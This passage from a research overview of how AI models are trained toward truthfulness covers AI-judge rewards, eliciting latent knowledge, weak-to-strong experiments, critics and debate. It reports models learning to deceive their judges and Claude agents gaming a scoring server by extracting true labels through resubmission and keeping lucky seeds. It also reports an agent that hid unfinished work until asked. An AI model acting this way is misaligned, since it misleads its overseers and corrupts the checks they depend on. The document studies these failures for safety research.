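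An outside validator checks that criterion. If the critic has found a real error, it gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic gains nothing by inventing faults, because the validator rejects them.

The researchers trained the system on biographies of 120 people, using a validator that checked claims against Wikipedia, and tested it on 50 other people. In eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. After RLAC training, the average biography still contained about 24 correct facts and three wrong ones. Checking one random fact in such a biography would find an error about 11% of the time, so RLAC depends on a critic that can pick out the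 facts likely to be wrong.

A reward of 1 therefore means only that the critic found no error, and the answer may still contain one. Training and the final test used the same scoring tool, so the results don't reveal the tool's own errors. People decide which source counts as the truth and supply its contents through Wikipedia. For a disputed reading of a contract, a critic could name the weak point, but there may be nothing to check that criticism against.

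### How models fool learned checkers

A learned checker makes mistakes, and a model in training finds them. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly accepted as met a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

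With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising.

About a third of the mistakes came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that warned about ibuprofen but not aspirin. Another third came from giving credit for something the answer never stated, and the rest from accepting a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

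The rubrics caused a second problem, which even the strong judge did not prevent. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, as in the warfarin example but on a larger scale. In RubricHub, which supplied the rubrics, 90.2% of criteria only require that something be present, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points and loses few for false claims.

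Judges that reason before scoring can fail less noticeably. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then used them to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored worse with the larger judge, which exposed the problem. Models trained with reasoning judges kept scoring well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to deceive the larger judge too. The tactic also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence if the same trick works on both judges, so people also need to read a sample of the answers.

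Researchers disagree about how accurate a checker needs to be. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, a small checker agreed with human markings on 82.7% of difficult cases, yet training with it cut a model's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. Training with a stronger checker raised the score to 31.8%. They conclude that even slight imperfection can ruin training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the same small checker improved a different model's score on different problems, from 35.2% to 37.7%. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from those a model can learn to exploit, which should do far more damage.

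### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalise what a rubric overlooks. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split each answer into units of about a sentence. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct, and recall is the usual rubric score. The reward combines them:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β below 1 gives more weight to precision than to recall. In the warfarin example, one of the false answer's four sentences is wrong, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 1. The accurate but incomplete answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. With β at 1, both score 0.86. With β at 0.5, the accurate answer scores 0.94 and the false one 0.79. The developer therefore has to choose how heavily to penalize falsehoods, as with the penalty for wrong answers in the previous section.

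In the medical experiment, a model trained on rubric coverage alone won only 10.6% of comparisons with the model it started from. The new reward raised this to 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. But one language model decided which sentences were correct, and another picked the winners. If both models treat the same false claim as true, the method will reward that claim.

Other remedies change the rubric or the way its points add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes that in a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. One alternative it describes is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. An answer that recommends paracetamol and explains when to seek urgent care, but omits the warning about other painkillers, would normally earn 8 of 12 points. If the rubric's first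 two criteria form a group, it earns 3. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training as the model makes new kinds of error.

Developers can also check for problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then tracking the share of criteria that the first accepts and the second rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is hidden. In their runs, this gap stopped shrinking at about the point where real improvement stopped, so a developer could use it to decide when to end training.

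### Truth, or approval by a machine?

One way to classify these rewards is by whether they would change if the facts were different but the answer and the checker's beliefs stayed the same. A reward based on an expert's reference would change if the reference changed with the facts. The same holds for a claim that RLAC's validator looks up. A rubric reflects only the facts that its author wrote into the criteria. A judge with no reference would give the same score unless it could work out the answer itself, as it often can in maths.

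By this standard, the first two methods and RLAC train for truth to the extent that their references and sources are correct. A rubric trains for truth on the points it lists and for approval on everything else. An AI judge that scores open-ended chat from its own knowledge trains for the judge's approval. That approval may still be better than a hurried person's, since a model can read a whole document in seconds and apply the same criteria to every answer. But the judge will repeat any systematic error at every step of training, and AI judges have biases, including a preference for text like their own.

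A developer can measure the damage in the same way as with human evaluators, by using questions with gold labels to compare the judge's false positive rates before and after training. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel in place of gold labels, and they treat it as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

### Defining truth-seeking by what it is not

Where nobody has a reference, a developer might instead reward good habits of reasoning, if somebody could say what they are. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety research, separates truth-seeking from honesty with an imaginary chatbot of 1543, trained on church texts. When a user asks whether the Earth goes round the Sun, an honest chatbot reports what its training has led it to believe. A truth-seeking one weighs that belief against astronomical observations. The post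 finds this hard to define directly, so it lists seven things that truth-seeking excludes:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding offence at the expense of the evidence
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- letting a user's opinion shape the model's own reasoning
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to be proved wrong

The research behind the post found promising measures for the first six. For the first three, the best AI judge's scores correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings, similar to the agreement between two committees reviewing the same conference papers. Nobody knows whether that correlation would hold if a model were trained to score well with the judge. Improvement on one measure rarely carried over to another, and about half the time it had no effect or made the other worse. The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster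 of separate abilities, so a single score for it would be misleading.

One of the training methods, which resembles a rubric, rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations in a human's answer and did not penalise extra ones. The model got better at thinking of considerations, but it did not obviously get better at judging them. Similarly, rubric training made medical answers more complete without making them more accurate.

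The measure of confirmation bias needs no answer key at all. It uses the martingale property, a rule of probability which implies that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to become more confident after reading a report, it should be more confident already. In symbols, for any starting belief p,

E[belief after − belief before | belief before = p] = 0

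For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance might expect a report to move this to either 80% or 30%. The move to 80% must then have a probability of 60%, so that the expected rise (0.6 × 20 points) equals the expected fall (0.4 × 30 points).

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the rule into a test. A judge model reads another model's reasoning and estimates how strongly it believes a claim before and after. Across many questions, they fit a straight line:

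change in belief = M × belief before + constant + error

The slope M should be 0. A positive M means a model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed. The tests covered six models on forecasting, paper review and debates about values, with three kinds of instruction. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 cases. It averaged 0.04 per step in forecasting and 0.10 in debates about values, where no outcome can correct a model. Random errors in measuring a model's starting belief would push M below 0, so they cannot explain the positive values.

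In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from 0. The researchers did not find this link in paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable. A positive score can also have a harmless cause. If a model's initial judgments are too cautious, good evidence will tend to push them further in the same direction.

He and colleagues suggest trying the score as a training objective. It would be a poor objective on its own, because a model whose judgments never changed would score exactly 0, however wrong they were.

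## Training a strong model on labels from a weaker judge

A developer training the most capable model available may have no reference for checking the model's answers and no judge as capable as the model. The model may then work out facts the judge doesn't know, and a reward based on the judge's verdicts can penalise the model for stating them.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a possible plan (a sequence of actions) and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan whose video should get the best rating.

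Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. If a plan ends with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, the video looks as good as if the diamond had stayed safe. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the swap somewhere in its calculations, and in this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

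The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can give reliable answers only about plans they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those plans and hopes it will also answer honestly about the others. Two very different reporters would do well in this training: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into words, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

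| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, diamond safe | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Simple plan, obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Complicated plan, hidden theft | Still there | Gone | Still there |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters earn full reward, however many labels there are. Adding the third makes training favour the simulator, because the person's label is wrong and only the simulator matches it. If 100 of 10,000 labels are mistakes of this kind, the simulator agrees with all 10,000 and the translator with 9,900. More labels with the same error rate would widen the gap. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help either. In an imagined dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that predicts what its questioner will believe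 answers "Yes".

A trusted person could improve the labels by operating the vault, staging a theft that fools other viewers, and labeling the video with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. But one that simulates a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would still answer correctly until the system used a trick that depended on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a model may learn such physics through training far more efficiently than any assistant can learn to explain it.

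A developer could also penalise reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that imitating a whole person takes more work than looking up a fact. But the work needed for imitation depends on how complicated human reasoning is, while the work needed for translation grows with the predictor, so translation could take more if the predictor is large enough. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

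These counterexamples show what could happen but give little evidence about how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. They also find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. Experiments can partly settle which of the two a real model learns.

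### Letting a small model play the judge

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to run such experiments before any model outstrips the people who supervise it. A small model takes the place of the person. The researchers train it on true labels and have it label new questions, with some mistakes. They then train a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they train a copy of the larger model on true labels to find out how well it could have done. Their measure compares the three scores:

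performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak judge) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak judge)

If the weak judge is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the judge and the copy, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its judge, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

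The measure has two weaknesses. It becomes very noisy when the judge is nearly as good as the copy trained on true labels. If the judge scores 60% and the copy scores 62%, an error of one point in the student's score changes the result by 0.5. The measure also doesn't show how many of the judge's mistakes the student repeats. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the student correctly answers 54 of the 60 questions the judge got right and 21 of the 40 it got wrong. The student scores 75%, which gives 0.75 on the measure, but it has repeated 19 of the judge's 40 mistakes. Developers should report the number of repeated mistakes too.

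The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a judge at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. For the smallest judge and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest judges recovered almost nothing. Adding models of intermediate size, each labelling for the next larger one, helped on chess but did little or nothing on the other tasks.

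The students did worst on the task most relevant to RLHF. When the researchers trained them as reward models for a chatbot, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) calls this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, though he adds that people differ from small models and that the argument is by analogy.

With limited training, a student can outdo its judge, apparently because it picks up whatever in the labels fits concepts it already has. With unlimited weak labels, it would learn to reproduce the judge exactly, mistakes included. Larger students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the gap between judge and student was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could identify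 it only by using true labels.

On questions with two options, a simple identity describes the gain:

gain = share of questions where the student corrects the judge − share where it spoils a right answer

In the example, that is 21% − 6% = 15%. A student that never disagrees with its judge gains nothing. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) develops a theory in which the size of the disagreement determines the gain, so a developer could predict the gain without true labels. By the identity, such a prediction has to assume that corrections outnumber spoiled answers by a known margin, and on a real task only gold labels can confirm that assumption.

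*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as a possible source of the corrections. A student that starts at 60% accuracy and learns from a judge at 70% can reach 75% if each can answer questions that the other can't. By the same reasoning, a student should learn less from an equally accurate judge whose mistakes it already shares.

### Nine Claude agents and a score to raise

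*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises it. The judge was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then gave the same task to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent had its own computing environment, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. After five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

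The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, most agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding made the agents do worse, apparently because it kept them from running a small test of an idea before committing to it.

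Several of the successful methods compare the weak labels with evidence from inside the student. One, which scored 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and gives more weight to the labels that match this pattern. It then adjusts the student so that its preferences are confident and stay the same when the order of the two answers changes. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and trains the student on the corrected probabilities.

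The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. The tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to judging maths solutions and computer programs, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods had managed about half as much. The second recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, where it relied on untrained abilities that the student mostly lacked.

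A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system brought no significant gain. According to the technical report, the trial used the method that had scored 0.78 on chat, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic, however, describes this method as the agents' most effective one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers.

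Some agents also gamed the score. On maths, one ignored the judge after finding that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the result. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and resubmitting, because a higher score meant the new answer was right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment. They disqualified the entries they caught.

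A more basic limit is that the search for methods depended on true labels. The students never trained on them, but the server used them to compute every score. No such server can exist for questions that nobody can answer. A developer would have to find a method on questions with known answers and then apply it to the rest, where the results on code and on the production model suggest it could fail. Later work has kept to problems with a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure.

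### Labels that predict one another

A developer could also do without the judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of questions itself and then train on its own labels. They look for the set of labels that scores highest on this formula:

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given its question and all the other labelled questions)) − number of contradictions

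The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests all the labels express one idea. The second term enforces simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. Without such rules, the model could make every label predictable by marking everything as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

The method searches for a high-scoring set of labels because there are too many possible sets to try them all. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it keeps a change that lowers the score, more often early on, so that it can recover from a bad start.

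The paper illustrates the idea with two pairs of claims. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Only one claim in each pair can be true. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model predicts each label with 90% probability when the labels favour honesty and correct code. The log probabilities then sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Labels that favour honesty but also cheating fit no single idea, so the model might give each only 30%, for a sum of −4.82. Labels that favour both lying and cheating do fit together, and at 70% each their sum is −1.43. These labels are logically consistent too, and they score lower than the first set only because the model finds them less natural.

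The results were good enough that the researchers at first suspected a mistake, and one of them replicated the work with separate code. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on each kind of label.

| Task | The model's own labels | True labels | Ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
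| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to truthfulness, because the method could have settled on a coherent set of wrong labels based on popular misconceptions, and it mostly avoided doing so. But the questions had been public for years, so the model may have seen the answers in its original training text. On Alpaca, the test labels were the majority votes of four people, so those figures measure approval.

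The researchers also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that Claude had labelled itself, and used it to train an assistant. Compared with an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, this one did better on chat and safety, worse on maths and code, and about the same on average. Another reward model graded the results, so this too is evidence about judged quality.

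The method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's answers matched this person's preferences no better than chance, since nothing connects the sun with quality in a poem. A developer who wants a model to apply an unusual standard still has to teach it with labels.

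### When a consistent falsehood wins

The same property can also make the method choose a false set of labels. Suppose the model predicts each label with 90% probability when the labels are true, but with 95% when they follow a popular belief that is wrong on many of the questions. Over 1,000 questions, the log probabilities sum to −105 for the true labels and −51 for the popular belief. Over 10,000, the sums are −1,054 and −513, so more data makes the wrong choice more certain, as it does with biased ratings. Checking for contradictions doesn't help if the popular belief contains none. Christiano and colleagues doubted for the same reason that consistency alone could expose a human simulator.

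In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. Instead of the 2025 method, they used a related one that needs less compute and has similar accuracy, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested probes of the model's internal activity. Some were designed to find a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial. Another was trained on true labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks.

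In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the model notices agreement more than punctuation or grammar.

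A more realistic test used public statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced coherent labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

Real data are often lopsided, as when almost every command that an AI agent runs is safe. After training on data that were 99% or 100% safe, most methods were poor at ranking malicious commands above safe ones. The probe trained on number comparisons did well with a 70-billion-parameter model, but not with an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on maths. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

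Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their data sets are artificial, and they tested no method that retrains the whole model. But their main warning still holds. People will most want these methods where nobody has true labels, which is also where a failure can go unnoticed. A developer can at least list the ideas a model is most likely to learn in place of the truth, such as popularity, political leaning or agreement with the user, and build a test set with gold labels in which each of them points to the wrong answer half the time.

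### How far people resemble small models

The experiments with small judges show that a student trained on flawed labels can outperform its judge, and that the training method matters a lot. They also take little compute, so researchers can discard bad ideas quickly. It is much less clear whether the gains would hold with people as the judges.

The most serious difference, which Burns and colleagues point out, is that a future model that learns from people may find it easier to imitate its judge than the students in these experiments do. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it probably has a detailed idea of what people believe, including what they get wrong. It is much less likely to have learned the peculiar mistakes of a small language model. The experiments may therefore make the human simulator in the vault example look less likely than it is.

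The students also had the advantage of learning from text that contained many examples of people doing the tasks well. Knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out. None of the experiments tested a student that was deliberately withholding what it knew. Leike argues that better elicitation would help even with such a student, because if spotting misconduct is easier than committing it, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch a model of similar size. But the developer would first have to train that monitor to recognise misconduct that people cannot see, which is the original problem.

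One experiment did use people as the weak judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The people were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model was right on about 80%, whether it was trained on its own labels or on true ones. A model trained on the people's labels did much worse. But only 53.8% of those training labels were right, which is close to chance, so they held little information for any method to learn from.

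A more informative test would use raters who are right fairly often but share some mistakes, on questions where experts know the answers. The developer would train a student model on the raters' labels, then compare how often it repeats the shared mistakes with how often it repeats mistakes that only one rater makes. If it corrects the individual mistakes but keeps the shared ones, it has learned to simulate the raters.

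### Truthful models as practice

Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) that developers practise on the models they already have. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The proposal is to build language models that are as useful as their competitors but rarely state negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A model that gets a fact wrong despite having the means to get it right shows the kind of failure that worries people about more powerful systems, rather than mere ignorance of a fact it has never come across.

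Hilton's provisional target was that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehood, and that 90% of AI researchers should fail to get the model to produce one in ten exchanges. The work would resemble the later problem in that the model has to stay competitive, rare failures matter, and simple human approval is not a good enough reward. It would also give organisations experience with the methods and with awkward policy questions, such as what a model should say about controversial subjects.

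Hilton grants that the proposed work might drift away from the hardest parts of the problem, and recommends that researchers also choose projects to test particular methods. A second objection is that the work might encourage developers to give models access to the outside world, as with WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked up references. Hilton replies that only very heavy restrictions would add much safety, and that it is better to discover the risks while little is at stake. A third is that more truthful models are more valuable commercially, so companies might do the work anyway or invest more in building larger models. Hilton thinks this is a minor concern but advises care over what to publish and release.

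Readers of the proposal raised a harder objection. One feared that developers would get honest answers to 98% of questions, all similar to the training data, and conclude that the problem was 98% solved, when nearly all the difficulty lay in the rest. Another suggested that techniques for making simple AIs truthful might stop working on clever ones, just as the methods that keep small children believing in Santa Claus stop working as they grow up. Hilton answered the first reader by proposing to search actively for tasks that make a model state falsehoods and train on those. The reader replied that this would only widen the range of questions similar to the training data.

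The objection has become stronger since 2022. Hilton had in mind tasks that take up to about ten minutes and need no special expertise, and people can check most of that work. The reports on current agents concern long tasks that people can't easily check. Hilton also expected the approach to be most useful if AI progressed gradually and took 10 to 40 years to transform society.

Applying the idea of a negligent falsehood strictly requires knowing what the model knows, but the idea is still useful. Hilton accepts reasonable judgements of how likely a falsehood is to be negligent, and a developer can often make such a judgement by rephrasing the question. Greenblatt's coding agent admitted that the restructuring was unfinished only when he asked, so it evidently could have given the right answer the first time.

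## Building AI help for evaluators: critiques, debate and smaller questions

AI help for evaluators depends on the premise that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Otherwise, people who could not write an answer could not judge one either, and would have to take the helper's word for it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. Most computer scientists also believe that computers can quickly check solutions to many problems they cannot quickly solve.

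Judging work is not always easier than producing it. Anyone can sign their own name, but it is hard to tell whether a signature is genuine. Evaluators also have to know what to look for, and Leike doubts that anyone has a good system for judging economic policy. He thinks AI alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, but Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge some of it even with careful procedures.

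Confirming a flaw is also much easier than confirming that there are none. If someone names the faulty line of a program and an input that makes it fail, a reviewer can check by running the program on that input, but to approve the program, the reviewer has to be confident about every line. A helper that points out flaws therefore makes it easier to reject bad work, but when it finds none, the reviewer still has to judge how likely it is to have missed one.

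### Critiques

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and describes the answer's flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one at OpenAI to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers wrote critiques of the model's summaries and judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. A single model learned to write the summaries and to imitate the labellers' critiques and judgments, so any information about mistakes available to the summariser should also be available to the critic.

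In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those with help also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each to be, and could adopt any of them. The table gives the results for summaries in which another labeller had planted a flaw and described it in advance.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
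| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid reports barely fell, so labellers did not find more flaws just by accepting the model's suggestions. Labellers with help also gave lower ratings to ordinary summaries by the model, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Those summaries had no planted flaws, so it is harder to tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Leike recommends planting flaws because it provides a known mistake in a realistic task. Results from this method can mislead if the helper learns to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw.

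The critic may also leave out a flaw it could have reported. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities shrank as models grew, which suggests that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't include in their critiques.

### Finding more flaws or inventing fewer

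*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They tried to choose bugs that an earlier critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

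Rewarding a critic for approval is risky because a rater may like a critique that makes an obscure false claim. The planted bug reduces this risk because the rater knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did.

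A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique of two passages and 0.4 to a critique of five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers do not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

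Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They did make fewer false claims than CriticGPT. The study did not test why, but it recorded what contractors did with the critic's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The number of real bugs in the joint review is

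bugs the critic found − real bugs the person deleted + bugs the person added

Suppose the critic reports 80 of 100 real bugs and 50 false ones. The person deletes 30 of the false reports and, by mistake, 5 real ones, then adds 5 real bugs that the critic missed. The joint review still has 80 real bugs but only 20 false ones. To find more real bugs than the critic alone, people would have to add more than they wrongly delete. These contractors were poorly equipped to do that, because they wrote short reviews when working alone and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

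CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique said the answer deserved a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive false critique could also lower a rating.

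McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but did not test this by training one. They warn that AI critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones, which more ratings would not average out. Their code samples were short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines.

More recent work suggests that explaining a flaw is harder to train than detecting it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic at Google DeepMind on maths solutions whose correctness they knew. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions, it learned to classify them accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge model of the truth, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy. The critic in the RLAC system described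 earlier avoids this difficulty because an outside validator checks its criticisms, so it does not have to persuade a judge.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

If a critic can mislead, a developer can have another model respond to it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable models argue for different answers in front of a judge, each sees the other's arguments, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. Training should favour honest answers if they are easier to defend than false ones.

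*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one step, which calls an outside library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version. A person can check which version the program uses in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

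In a debate, an honest opponent can defeat a false argument by exposing one false step, while the liar has to defend every step. A dishonest critic can also attack true steps, but the honest side can answer with evidence. This advantage disappears if the judge cannot recognise good evidence or the honest side cannot find the false step.

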